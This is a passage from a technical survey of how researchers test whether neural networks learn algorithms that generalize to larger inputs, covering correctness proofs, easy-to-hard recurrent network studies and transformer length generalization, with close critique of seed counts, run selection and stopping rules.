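The evidence was a plot of memory use during a single test sequence. The network focused sharply on one location at a time, moved steadily along the memory, and later read the same locations in the same order. The plot is good evidence of how the network copied that sequence, and it makes simple memorization very unlikely.

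But the pseudocode is more reliable than the network. A program that followed it would copy 120 items perfectly, since they fit into 128 locations, whereas the network wrote one item twice. Each step along the memory is exact in the pseudocode, while the network spreads its attention slightly over neighbouring locations. Graves and colleagues had added a mechanism to sharpen this focus, and thought that without it the network would probably lose precision over time. A proof that the network copies correctly would have to show that the sharpening always keeps its attention focused enough.

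### Reducing every length to a finite check

Cai and colleagues gave what they describe as the first proofs that a learned neural program is correct on inputs of any size. They used the neural programmer-interpreter, an LSTM that carries out a task by calling small subprograms, such as "add this column" or "move left". It works on an external scratch pad and learns from execution traces, which record the subprogram that a correct program calls at each step.

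In the standard version of addition, the main program loops over the columns. The LSTM's state persists from column to column, so a longer sum can always put it into a state that no earlier test has reached. Cai and colleagues changed the traces so that the program calls itself after every column. The interpreter resets the LSTM's state to zero at the start of each call, so the LSTM retains nothing from earlier columns and reads the carry from the scratch pad. Each call takes a fixed number of steps and depends on only two neighbouring columns.

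There are only finitely many combinations of digits and carries in two columns. Cai and colleagues constructed 20,181 addition problems that cover all of them and checked that the network took the right action at every step. Any longer sum consists of the same situations in a different order, so the network must get it right. Rounding errors can't build up from call to call, because every call starts from the same state. For topological sorting, which orders the points of a graph so that every arrow leads from an earlier point to a later one, Cai and colleagues needed 73 test graphs. For quicksort and a version of bubble sort, a single array of ten numbers covered every case.

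After training on 200 traces of sums with up to three digits, both the standard and the recursive network added correctly at every length tried, up to 5000 digits, so testing on longer sums did not distinguish them. Cai and colleagues found a difference when they trained both networks on only five one-digit sums. The recursive network could then add long numbers made up of those five sums, while the standard one failed.

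The proof depends on a complete list of situations, which Cai and colleagues had to work out by reasoning about each program. For addition, they assumed that both numbers have the same length and no leading zeros, though they say both restrictions can be removed. An earlier version of quicksort worked just as well in tests, but it was too complicated for them to list its cases, so they simplified it. For bubble sort, they showed the network which of two numbers was larger instead of the numbers themselves. They note that the method is impractical for inputs such as images of handwritten digits, where the number of cases is enormous.

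The supervision is a bigger limitation. To produce the traces, the experimenters need a working program for the task, already broken down into the right recursive calls. The network learns to follow this program reliably but doesn't discover it, whereas Kaiser and Sutskever's networks learned from questions and answers alone.

### Networks small enough to analyse by hand

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks without traces and proved some of them correct by following their calculations. They looked for networks that minimise the number of bits needed to describe the network plus the number needed to describe the data with its help. A network that memorises its examples needs a long description, so this measure favours simple rules.

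Their network for equal numbers of a's and b's has a single hidden unit, which works as a counter. Each a raises its value by exactly 1, and each b lowers it by the same amount. When the value returns to zero, the network predicts the end of the string. The proof lists the value of every unit after k a's and after k b's, and shows that the predicted probabilities are correct to within one in a million for any number of a's.

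They also proved that a network can add binary numbers of any length. It receives one bit of each number at a time, x and y, starting with the lowest, and keeps a carry c:

- sum: s = x + y + c
- new carry: c′ = s/2, rounded down
- output bit: s − 2c′

The carry starts at zero. If it is correct in one column, the formulas make it correct in the next, so it is correct in every column, however long the carry chain is. The network learned this from the 400 pairs of numbers up to 20. The bits arrive in matching pairs, the easier layout that Kaiser and Sutskever deliberately avoided.

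These proofs treat the networks' arithmetic as exact. On a computer using the common 32-bit number format, a counter that goes up by 1 at a time stops increasing at about 16.8 million, so the letter-counting network would fail on longer strings. The adder doesn't have this problem because its sum never exceeds 3.

To find such small networks, Lan, Geyer and colleagues kept a population of 125,000 networks in each run and changed and selected them over 25,000 generations, producing about 3 billion new candidates. The search failed to find a perfect network for equal numbers of four letters or for two kinds of bracket. For the brackets, they built a 23-unit network by hand that scored better than anything the search found, so the measure favoured a good solution that the search couldn't reach.

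The researchers ran each search three times and presented the network that scored best on the test strings. A proof about that network holds no matter how many others were tried, though choosing it this way would be a reason for caution if the evidence were only a test score.

Analysing weights can also show that a network has not learned the rule. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) derived conditions on the weights of a linear recurrent network that hold if and only if the network counts correctly. The networks they trained came close to these conditions but did not fully meet them. Training on longer sequences brought the weights closer, as we would expect from the 1/L limit on the mismatch.

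### Recent proofs

More recent proofs rely on less supervision than those of Cai and colleagues. Papazov and colleagues trained their networks on records of what a correct machine reads, writes and does next, but not on its internal states or the structure of its program. For binary addition, 25 records with numbers of up to three digits were enough, while decimal multiplication took 10,000.

They also trained a network with 4335 weights to act as a universal interpreter, which reads the description of any Turing machine and simulates it. The network learned from 75 records of five programs being simulated, and it also ran five new programs. Their proof for the interpreter has the same form as their proofs for arithmetic and needs the same assumption about drift.

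Papazov and colleagues justify training on records of behaviour with a theorem Gold published in 1967, which shows that no method can learn every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone. The theorem doesn't rule out learning a particular function from answers, and Lan, Geyer and colleagues' adder learned addition this way.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, also trained from answers alone and proved the trained networks themselves correct. The task was to decide from statements about family relations whether one person is another's ancestor. An existing language model processes the sentences, and a trained layer connects the facts. Ordinary attention blends many candidates, and small errors can grow as the number of candidates increases. Mohsenvand's layer counts the candidates that meet certain conditions, compares the counts, and outputs only the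 yes-or-no results. It repeats this several times, starting each round from the original input and the yes-or-no results so far.

No continuous values carry over between rounds, so a finite table can describe everything the trained layer does. Two finite checks on its weights then decide whether it is correct for every number of statements. The layers were trained on at most 16 statements, and the checks proved that all 23 layers that had learned the task are correct for every number. The proof assistant Lean also verified the proof for nine of them.

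The proofs assume that the family relations contain no cycles (nobody is their own ancestor) and take the language model's reading of the sentences as given. They cover only layers that had learned the task, so the result of 23 out of 23 doesn't measure how often training succeeds. The layer needs a lot of memory and computation on large problems, because it keeps a state for every pair of items and the computation in each round grows with the cube of the number of items.

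Some researchers have tried to prove that training produces a correct network. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that two-layer networks can learn to carry out binary instructions exactly, including addition and multiplication. The number of training examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible inputs. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks with a fixed amount of memory. More memory requires a larger input layer and new training, so the result does not extend to longer numbers.

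*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for computations in which each point of a graph exchanges messages with its neighbours. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how extremely wide networks learn, and approximates the ideal network by averaging many trained ones.

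## Protocols in easy-to-hard studies of recurrent networks

A Neural GPU runs one step per input symbol, so the length of a problem determines the number of steps. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, removed this link by training networks whose central block can run any number of times, then running the block for longer on harder problems. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, improved the design and tested it on much larger problems. Experimenters using these networks also have to choose when to stop the block.

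### More iterations for harder problems

The network of Schwarzschild and colleagues has one input layer, a recurrent block of four layers, and three output layers. Every pass through the block uses the same weights, so 10 iterations make a network of 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers without adding weights. Each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so the network can accept problems of any size, but information travels slowly. In a 512-bit string, the first bit can't affect the last until it has passed through about 511 layers, which takes more than 100 iterations.

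The networks learned three tasks. In prefix sums, each output bit shows whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so 1011 becomes 1101. In mazes, the network marks the shortest path, and in chess puzzles it marks the squares where the best move starts and ends. Both teams measured accuracy as the share of outputs that were entirely correct.

| Task | Training problems | Harder problems, Schwarzschild and colleagues | Harder problems, Bansal and colleagues |
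|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 36 to 48 bits | 48 and 512 bits |
| Mazes | 9×9 | 13×13 | 13×13, 59×59, 201×201 and one of 801×801 |
| Chess | 600,000 easiest puzzles | puzzles with higher difficulty ratings | puzzles ranked from 600,000 to 1.1 million |

The baseline was an ordinary network of the same depth with separate weights in every layer. At equal depth, the recurrent network was only slightly better: with 44 layers, it solved 31% of 40-bit strings, compared with 25% for the baseline. More iterations raised its score above 90%. Depth alone doesn't explain this gain, because ordinary networks with up to 528 layers never scored above 53%. On 13×13 mazes, networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half, and five more iterations raised this above 70%. The gains on chess were modest. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the puzzle ratings, which come from games against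 human players, may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

They report averages and standard errors over "several trials" without saying how many. Their computing totals suggest very few. A maze network took about seven hours to train, and all the maze training took one week on one graphics processor, which is enough time for 24 networks. Yet they give at least 20 separate averages for mazes. The chess total is enough for about five networks. Either the totals leave out some runs, or each average covers hardly more than one run.

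### Much larger problems

The 2021 networks often lost a correct answer if the block kept running, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. They made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, gives the block the original problem again at every iteration, so errors in its memory can't erase the problem. The second, progressive training, runs the network for a random number of iterations without adjusting the weights, then trains it to reach the solution from that point in a further random number of iterations. This discourages the network from learning behaviour that works only at a particular iteration.

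They used at most 30 iterations in training and up to about 1000 in the main maze tests. The table shows each version's average accuracy at its best iteration.

| Version | 512-bit prefix sums | 59×59 mazes | Chess puzzles 600,000 to 700,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Original recurrent design | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| With progressive training | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
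| With recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| With both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounted for most of the improvement on the two tasks where problems grow in size. To see how it helps, Bansal and colleagues ran networks on a maze for 50 iterations, then replaced their memory with the memory from a different maze. Only the networks with recall recovered and solved the original maze.

The new design solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201. In 20 of the others it got one pixel wrong out of 166,464, and it never got more than seven wrong, so its per-pixel accuracy across the 100 mazes was above 99.999%. A network also solved the single 801×801 maze, using the equivalent of about 100,000 layers.

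Bansal and colleagues also tried a training loss that penalised slow solutions. Networks trained this way solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones, a failure that tests on smaller mazes would not have revealed.

### Which runs and problems the averages cover

The test lengths for prefix sums came from a public package described in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021). The package contains 10,000 random strings for each length from 16 to 64 bits, and for 72, 128, 256 and 512 bits. Bansal and colleagues used the longest strings available, so they did not stop at a length that happened to suit their network. The earlier study stopped at 48 bits, and its design later scored 0% at 512 bits.

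Both teams left out runs that failed on the easy problems. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept only prefix-sum networks with 100% training accuracy, and don't say how many they discarded. Bansal and colleagues removed networks below 99% from their averages:

- 6 of the 20 prefix-sum networks with progressive training but no recall
- one in five of the maze networks with recall
- about half of the chess networks

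This selection rule does not require answers to the hard problems, but it excludes every run that failed a first test from the averages. If the discarded maze networks solved no 59×59 mazes, the average over all runs would be about 78% instead of 97%.

Bansal and colleagues used easy problems to choose which saved version of each network to test. But they chose the network's width (400 values per position) and the number of training iterations (30) after comparing accuracy on hard problems, 512-bit strings, the same test that produced their main result.

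Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, trained 30 prefix-sum networks with recall and progressive training but a width of only 32, and plotted every run. Only 2 of the 30 got more than 90% of 512-bit strings right. Bansal and colleagues had also found that accuracy rises with width, so the retest doesn't contradict their original result. But it shows how much that result depends on the width, which they chose with the help of hard problems.

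Bear and colleagues traced the failures to internal values that grow from one iteration to the next. They limited the block so that each iteration brings any two memory states closer together. If G is the block and a and b are two states, then

‖G(a) − G(b)‖ ≤ K ‖a − b‖, with K slightly below 1

A standard theorem then guarantees that the memory settles into a single final state, though not that this state contains the right answer. With this limit and some smaller changes, 28 of 30 networks passed 90%. The difference from 2 of 30 is far too large to be due to chance. On mazes, the researchers ran 14 networks of each design but trained them on 17×17 mazes, because on 9×9 mazes their own design often learned trivial solutions that did not extrapolate. They tested on 33×33 mazes, so the increase in size was much smaller than in the original study.

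### Hard in size only

The large test problems were still random. This is less of a weakness for prefix sums than it was for addition, where long random sums contain hardly any long carries. The last output bit depends on every input bit, so a longer random string requires the network to keep track of the sum for longer. But some patterns remain rare. Only about two of 10,000 random 512-bit strings contain a run of 20 or more 0s, so a network that made errors only during such runs would still score about 99.98%.

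The random mazes in the shared dataset never contain loops, and their starting point is always a dead end. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied these features as well as size to test the best published maze network of Bansal and colleagues. The network solved all 100 mazes of the original kind at each size from 9×9 to 99×99. When the starting point could have several open neighbours, its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although these mazes were no larger than the ones it had trained on. When the mazes contained loops, accuracy fell rapidly, and extra iterations did not help.

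The mistakes on mazes with loops suggest that the network had learned something close to dead-end filling, a simple algorithm that repeatedly blocks off dead ends until only the route remains. Dead-end filling works on every maze without loops, but it leaves loops in the answer because they have no dead ends. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the network gave the same output as dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including many of the same wrong answers. But the network had learned only an approximation of the algorithm, because it made errors that dead-end filling does not make when the starting point had several neighbours.

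Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on data that included some mazes with loops. Even a small share of loops greatly improved overall accuracy but made the networks worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The original network's perfect scores on large mazes are evidence that it could extrapolate to larger sizes, but they don't show that it had learned to solve mazes in general.

### Choosing when to stop

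If A(t) is the share of hard problems that a network solves after t iterations, an experimenter can report at least three different scores:

- **Fixed budget:** A(T), for a number of iterations T chosen in advance.
- **Confidence rule:** for each problem, the output from the iteration at which the network gave its answer the highest probability.
- **Peak accuracy:** the largest value of A(t) over all the iterations tried.

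An experimenter can apply the first two protocols without the answers to the hard problems, but peak accuracy requires those answers because the experimenter has to score the outputs of every iteration to find the best one. Peak accuracy is a form of best-of-N reporting in which the N candidates are iterations of one network instead of separately trained networks.

Schwarzschild and colleagues used the confidence rule for their recurrent networks. In mazes, for example, they averaged the network's confidence over all pixels at each iteration and took the output with the highest average. Bansal and colleagues kept this rule for the original design but plotted the ordinary output of their new networks at every iteration. Their tables list peak accuracy. Reporting the peak makes little difference for the new design, whose accuracy stays almost level afterward, but it helps the older networks,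 whose accuracy rises and then falls.

Stopping a network when its memory stops changing can fail even if the network works well. Bansal and colleagues thought that their networks settled into a fixed state. Knutson and colleagues followed the maze network for 3400 iterations and found that its answer was correct but its memory usually ended up alternating between two states, so a program waiting for the memory to settle would never have stopped in those cases.

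Recent chess results show how much the stopping point can matter. In *DART*, which introduces a new training method of the same name, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with recall on the easiest 500,000 puzzles, using 30 iterations, and tested them on puzzles ranked from 600,000 to 700,000.

| Training method | Peak | After 40 iterations | After 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.8% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
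| DART | 84.8% | 28.6% | 11.1% |
| Progressive | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| DART and progressive | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

DART alone has the best peak, but after 50 iterations it is far behind both progressive methods. Adding DART to progressive training makes no real difference to the result after 50 iterations. Tran and colleagues report both the peak and the result after 50 iterations, so readers can see DART's collapse.

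Peak accuracy is not very misleading for chess. Standard training peaked at iteration 30 and DART at iteration 31, so someone who stopped after the number of iterations used in training would have come close to both peaks without using the answers to the hard problems. That rule works for chess because the board never grows, but it would fail on large mazes, which need far more iterations than the training examples.

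An even more generous score counts a problem as solved if the network gives the right answer at any iteration. In a sample of 512 chess puzzles, a network with standard training gave the right move at some iteration in 84.8% of them, but its answer at the last iteration was wrong in every case.

### DART and the runs that fail

DART (Tran et al., September 2026) argues that training often produces networks that fail on harder problems because the number of wrong answers grows so quickly as problems get larger. A larger maze, for example, has far more wrong paths but still only one correct path. Standard training rewards the exact answer and gives the network little guidance about how to stay close to it over many iterations.

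DART adds random noise to the right answer to create many slightly blurred versions of it. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish these versions from the main network's outputs. The main network learns both to match the right answer and to get a high score from the critic. The critic is not needed after training.

They trained on 9×9 mazes. Networks given standard training already solved 99.9% of mazes at 13×13, the size Schwarzschild and colleagues had used, so a test at that size would have shown almost no benefit. The methods differed clearly at 31×31. Label smoothing, one of the alternatives in the table, mixes the right answer with a small amount of every possible answer.

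| Training method | Peak accuracy on 31×31 mazes (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 73.9 ± 26.0% |
| Progressive | 75.0 ± 16.7% |
| Blurred answers without a critic | 59.6 ± 38.9% |
| Label smoothing | 98.2 ± 0.6% |
| DART | 99.9 ± 0.1% |
| DART and progressive | 98.8 ± 1.3% |

The standard deviations are large because some runs succeeded and others failed. With standard training, one run solved nearly every maze and another only 47.9%. The average and standard deviation of these two scores match the published figures exactly, so there were probably only two runs. Tran and colleagues don't state how many runs there were, but for chess they also list two peak iterations for each method. DART's maze figures must come from more runs or a different formula, because if there were only two runs, one would have scored above 100%.

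Two runs are too few to measure a success rate. If standard training works half the time, a method that is no better would still succeed in both runs a quarter of the time. The evidence for DART is stronger, because variants with less noise, a simpler critic or progressive training also averaged between 96% and 99.9%. With the main version, that makes at least eight runs, and apparently none of them collapsed.

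The baseline is harder to interpret. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks averaged 97.3% on much larger mazes with progressive training, while Tran and colleagues' networks, which were the same size, averaged 75.0%. Bansal and colleagues removed one run in five for poor training accuracy, but Tran and colleagues mention no such rule. Each run's score and training accuracy would show whether this accounts for the gap.

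The maze results also only partly support the explanation about wrong answers. Both standard training runs had the same number of wrong paths, but only one learned to avoid them. The explanation may account for why training permits bad solutions, but not for why one seed leads to a bad solution and another doesn't. Label smoothing uses no information about the structure of mazes, yet it did almost as well as DART on them. It did poorly on chess, where DART had the highest peak.

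Tran and colleagues also compared how the networks' answers changed over time on 128 mazes. The network with standard training ended with 43.8% of them right, so it was almost certainly the failed run. The comparison describes well how a failed run behaves, but it doesn't describe the run that succeeded.

For a test on Sudoku, Tran and colleagues used a Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that repeatedly revises a draft answer. They trained it on grids with 20% of the cells hidden. On test grids with half the cells hidden, DART raised its accuracy from about 32% to 38%. They selected the saved version of the network by its score on validation puzzles that also had half their cells hidden, so the answers to hard puzzles affected the choice. For mazes and chess, they made this choice using easy problems.

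### Fifteen runs on eleven algorithms

Tanneberg, Rueckert and Peters (2021), in *Evolutionary Training and Abstraction Yields Algorithmic Generalization of Neural Computers*, came much closer to measuring success rates. They trained the Neural Harvard Computer, a network with an external memory, on 11 algorithms and reported all 15 runs for each. Training problems went up to difficulty level 10, and the tests used levels 100, 500 and 1000. A run counted as perfect at a level if it solved every test problem at that level, usually 50.

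| Algorithm | Perfect runs at level 1000 |
|---|---|
| Two search and two planning tasks, arithmetic expressions, reversing, finding duplicates | 15 of 15 on each |
| Copying | 14 of 15 |
| Addition | 12 of 15 |
| Repeated copying | 12 of 15 |
| Sorting | 11 of 15 |

Altogether, 154 of 165 runs were perfect. All 165 had solved the training levels, so the 11 failures appeared only on harder problems. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%. The test was also demanding because a single sorting problem at level 1000 requires more than a million correct steps.

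Tanneberg and colleagues' networks had much more help than those of Schwarzschild and colleagues. The training program checked at every step whether the network had applied the right operation to the right data. Separate modules, either trained beforehand or designed by hand, handled the data, so the network had to learn the order in which to apply the operations but not how to carry them out.

### A benchmark with one fixed jump in size

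Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, tried to remove the choice of test size by setting a standard test for 30 textbook algorithms, with 1000 training examples of 16 items and usually 32 test examples of 64 items. They chose saved versions by their score on other 16-item problems, and the best design averaged about 51% on the larger ones. The fixed sizes make results comparable, but don't show where between 16 and 64 items a network starts to fail. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, criticise the test distribution. Most of the graphs are random, usually with each possible link present half the time, so they look much alike and a network can score well with a shortcut. One of their own networks scored 98.69% at finding bridges, links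 whose removal splits a graph in two. They warn against concluding that it had solved the task, because most bridges in the test lie on simple chains that branch off the rest of the graph. They also found that scores on the easy problems were a poor guide for choosing networks. On a related task, every design scored 100% on 16-item graphs, but between 69% and 88% on the larger ones.

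## Protocols in length-generalization studies of transformers and other sequence models

Transformer researchers usually call extrapolation to longer inputs length generalization. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) ran one of the largest comparisons, with 20,910 training runs on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory an ideal machine needs to solve them. Checking whether a string has an even number of 1s takes only a fixed number of states, reversing a string takes a stack, and duplicating one takes a tape that the machine can read anywhere. They tested whether this ranking predicts which networks extrapolate. The networks included a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer, a stack-augmented network and a recurrent network with a memory tape.

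"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" (2022) trained networks on random sequences of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. It scored each network by its per-symbol accuracy, averaged over all the test lengths, and counted 90% as success. On a task with binary answers, a network that is perfect up to length 408 and guesses beyond that would score 90%, so the score doesn't show the length at which a network starts to fail.

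The main results give the best score among ten seeds and several training settings. An appendix gives averages over seeds.

| Task and network | Best run | Average ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Even or odd number of 1s (parity), simple recurrent network | 100.0% | 95.5 ± 14.2% |
| Reversing, stack-augmented network | 100.0% | 96.2 ± 12.1% |
| Binary addition, tape network | 100.0% | 74.3 ± 10.6% |
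| Binary addition, stack-augmented network | 52.7% | 50.9 ± 0.9% |
| Sorting five kinds of symbol, transformer | 91.9% | 35.7 ± 23.1% |
| Parity, transformer | 52.0% | 50.4 ± 0.7% |

Delétang and colleagues chose the maximum because it better shows whether a design can learn the right algorithm "at all". That reason is sound, because one success is enough to show that a design can learn it. As with any best-of-N score, the transformer's failure on parity (52%) is much more informative than the tape network's success on addition (100%). If the 100% and that average come from the same ten seeds, only one run can have scored above 90%.

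The searches also differed in size. For each task, the tape network had 180 runs, the transformer 150, and the simple recurrent and stack-augmented networks 30 each. A design that succeeds in 1% of runs has an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in 180 runs, but only a 26% chance in 30. The difference in search size probably doesn't explain the results on addition, because the stack-augmented network's scores are all close to the 50% expected from guessing.

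Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the networks. When reversing a sequence, the stack-augmented network pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them all, as a correct program would. A transformer that had to track a position on a circle of five places had learned to measure the frequency of each kind of move instead of counting the moves. At any fixed length, the frequencies determine the counts, but one extra move changes the frequencies less as the sequence grows. This explains why the transformer scored 62%, which is well short of success but well above the 20% expected from guessing.

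### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

The table's averages of about 96% for parity and reversing may each combine nine perfect runs with one clear failure. On parity, nine runs at 100% and one at 55% would give exactly the published average of 95.5% and standard deviation of 14.2 points. On reversing, nine perfect runs and one at about 62% would reproduce both published figures. The best simple recurrent network, which has no stack, also scored 62% on reversing, so the failed run probably never learned to use its stack.

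Transformers trained on addition show a similar instability. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to 40 digits, and these could reach 100 digits. But Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* that the result depended heavily on the starting weights and the order of the training data. Networks that performed well at the training lengths could still differ at longer ones.

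Kuo and colleagues separated the effects of starting weights and data order in their own networks by fixing each in turn and varying the other. In both sets of runs, the differences on long inputs stayed at least as large as when both varied, so either source of randomness is enough to turn a success into a failure. An experimenter who fixed only one would wrongly believe the variation was under control.

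The next table shows how many seeds it takes to describe such results. It applies the formula used earlier for success rates and adds the usual 95% range for a standard deviation. That range assumes scores that follow a bell curve, so it understates the uncertainty when runs split into successes and failures.

| Seeds | True success rate if all succeed | True success rate if none succeeds | True spread if the measured one is 10 points |
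|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 44% | at most 56% | 5 to 63 points |
| 5 | at least 57% | at most 43% | 6 to 29 points |
| 7 | at least 65% | at most 35% | 6 to 22 points |
| 10 | at least 72% | at most 28% | 7 to 18 points |
| 32 | at least 89% | at most 11% | 8 to 13 points |

Three seeds can support a claim that a method often works. They say almost nothing about how much its results vary.

### Making runs more alike

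Two studies from 2026 try to reduce the variation between runs. Kuo and colleagues used looped transformers, which apply the same three layers repeatedly, and compared four ways of setting the number of loops during training. The first always used 20 loops, the second used one loop per input symbol, and the third added a random number between −5 and 5 to the number of input symbols. In the fourth, a small added component learned when to stop. It assigned a probability to stopping after each loop, and the training program drew a stopping point from those probabilities. Training then made stopping points that led to smaller errors more likely.

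Kuo and colleagues trained 32 seeds per schedule on binary addition and 18 on each of three other tasks. All the networks trained on lengths below 20 and were tested on every fifth length from 20 to 60. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol was right, including the end marker.

Kuo and colleagues' main score counts a problem as solved if the network gives the right answer after some number of loops, up to two more than the problem's length. This is the most generous of the stopping rules described for recurrent networks, because it requires knowing the answer to every problem. Kuo and colleagues say that nobody could use it in practice, and they also report accuracy under a stopping rule that doesn't need the answers.

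| Task | Loops in training | Right after any number of loops | Right under a usable stopping rule | Standard deviation between runs (any-loop score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 |
| Addition | input length | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 |
| Addition | input length ± 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 |
| Addition | learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 |
| Copying | 20 | 62.3% | 33.0% | 27.7 |
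| Copying | input length | 68.7% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| Copying | input length ± 5 | 55.9% | 54.4% | 8.5 |
| Copying | learned | 43.2% | 41.3% | 2.7 |

The ranking of the loop schedules depends on how they are scored. On addition, always using 20 loops scores higher than the randomized schedule if a correct answer at any loop counts, but the randomized schedule gets far more sums right if the loop is chosen by a rule that could be used in practice. The ranking also reverses on copying, where the input-length schedule is first on the any-loop score and the randomized schedule is first under the usable rule.

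Learned stopping made results vary much less between runs on all four tasks, and with 32 seeds the reduction on addition is well established. But the runs were not always accurate. On copying, learned stopping had the smallest spread and the lowest any-loop accuracy. Even on addition, where it did best, average accuracy was at least 90% only up to length 30.

Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, added an attention mechanism to a recurrent network. At each step the network computes a proposed change to its memory, and the mechanism uses the last 40 proposals to make a small correction before the change takes effect. The task was to keep a running total, modulo 5, of random digits from 0 to 4. Training used sequences of length 1 to 40, and the main score is the share of 1024 sequences for which the final total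 is right.

Goo and colleagues trained each main design with seven random seeds and listed every run. The table shows the accuracies at length 80. The middle column is for networks with the new attention in the top layer, and the last column is for networks with ordinary attention and an equally long window in that layer.

| Seed | Short attention only | Attention to memory writes | Longer ordinary attention |
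|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 83.4% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 43 | 85.6% | 68.5% | 69.2% |
| 44 | 44.1% | 65.7% | 78.3% |
| 45 | 86.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| 46 | 33.1% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| 47 | 86.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |
| 48 | 65.2% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Average ± standard deviation | 69.2 ± 22.4% | 70.8 ± 8.3% | 74.7 ± 6.2% |

With attention to memory writes, average accuracy stays about the same and the spread falls by almost two thirds. Five of the seven runs got worse, while the two weakest gained 22 and 29 points. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the pass mark. At 60%, five runs pass with short attention and all seven pass with each of the others. At 80%, four runs pass with short attention, one with attention to memory writes, and two with longer ordinary attention, and no run reaches 90% with any of the three.

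Goo and colleagues tried three strengths for the correction on seeds 42 to 44, then ran the one that combined a similar average with a smaller spread on more seeds. Choosing a setting for its small spread makes the spread on those first three seeds look better than it should. In the list, the four seeds added later still have a standard deviation of 9.9 points with the new attention and 25.2 without it, so the reduction in spread doesn't seem to come from the choice of setting.

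For their main results, Goo and colleagues used the network from the end of training. As a check, they also picked the saved version with the smallest error on separate problems of length 40. This raised the average to 74.9% for short attention and 71.8% for attention to memory writes only, reversing their order. The spread was smaller with the new attention under both rules.

Results on longer tests limit what can be concluded about extrapolation. At length 160, all three averages were between 30% and 33%, and at length 320 they were close to the 20% expected from guessing. The standard deviations at length 320 were also small, because nearly every run had failed.

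### Crediting one success

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories about which tasks a transformer can solve. They went back to using the best run because most of these theories concern whether a suitable set of weights exists, not how often training finds it.

For each task, they combined three network sizes with nine positional encodings (the methods that tell a transformer where each symbol stands) and trained five seeds of each combination. That makes 135 runs per task, all trained on problem sizes 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They corrected accuracy for guessing:

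normalized accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Here a is the share of correct answers and b is the share expected by chance. A task counts as solved at a given size if a single trained network scores above 90% at every test size up to that one. For a yes-or-no question, 90% after the correction for chance means 95% before it, which allows one wrong answer in twenty. Scores on addition and bracket tasks are not corrected, and an answer counts as correct only if all of it is right.

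The task with one kind of bracket and unlimited nesting counts as solved up to size 256 because one run in 135 succeeded. The successful network was medium-sized, had no positional encoding and used a marker at the start of the input. The other four seeds of that combination failed. This fits the claim that a suitable transformer exists and that training can find it. It gives very little information about how reliably training does so, since one success in five is compatible with any true rate from about 4% to 62%.

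In a second experiment, Altabaa and colleagues tested on problems no larger than the training problems, and the same bracket task counted as hard. They used a single combination with a different positional encoding, and it succeeded only up to size 64. A task can therefore be rated easy on inputs longer than those in training and hard on inputs of familiar length, simply because one experiment searched 27 combinations and the other tried one.

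Failures also need careful interpretation. No run in the search extrapolated on addition, although Zhou, Alon and colleagues had achieved this with reversed digits and index hints. Altabaa and colleagues mention earlier successes of this kind and suspect that training is the obstacle, because accuracy on addition varied widely between seeds and rose with more data. Training also seems to be why the networks failed on parity. Those in the second experiment could not fit even their training examples, so their failures on new inputs are weak evidence of what a transformer could represent.

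A study that uses only a few seeds can also involve a choice among designs. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided a transformer's eight layers between an encoder, which processes the known input in parallel, and a decoder, which passes its result from each symbol to the next. They tried five divisions, with three seeds for each, and reported averages with standard deviations.

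| Task | Training | Test | Best division (encoder + decoder) | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
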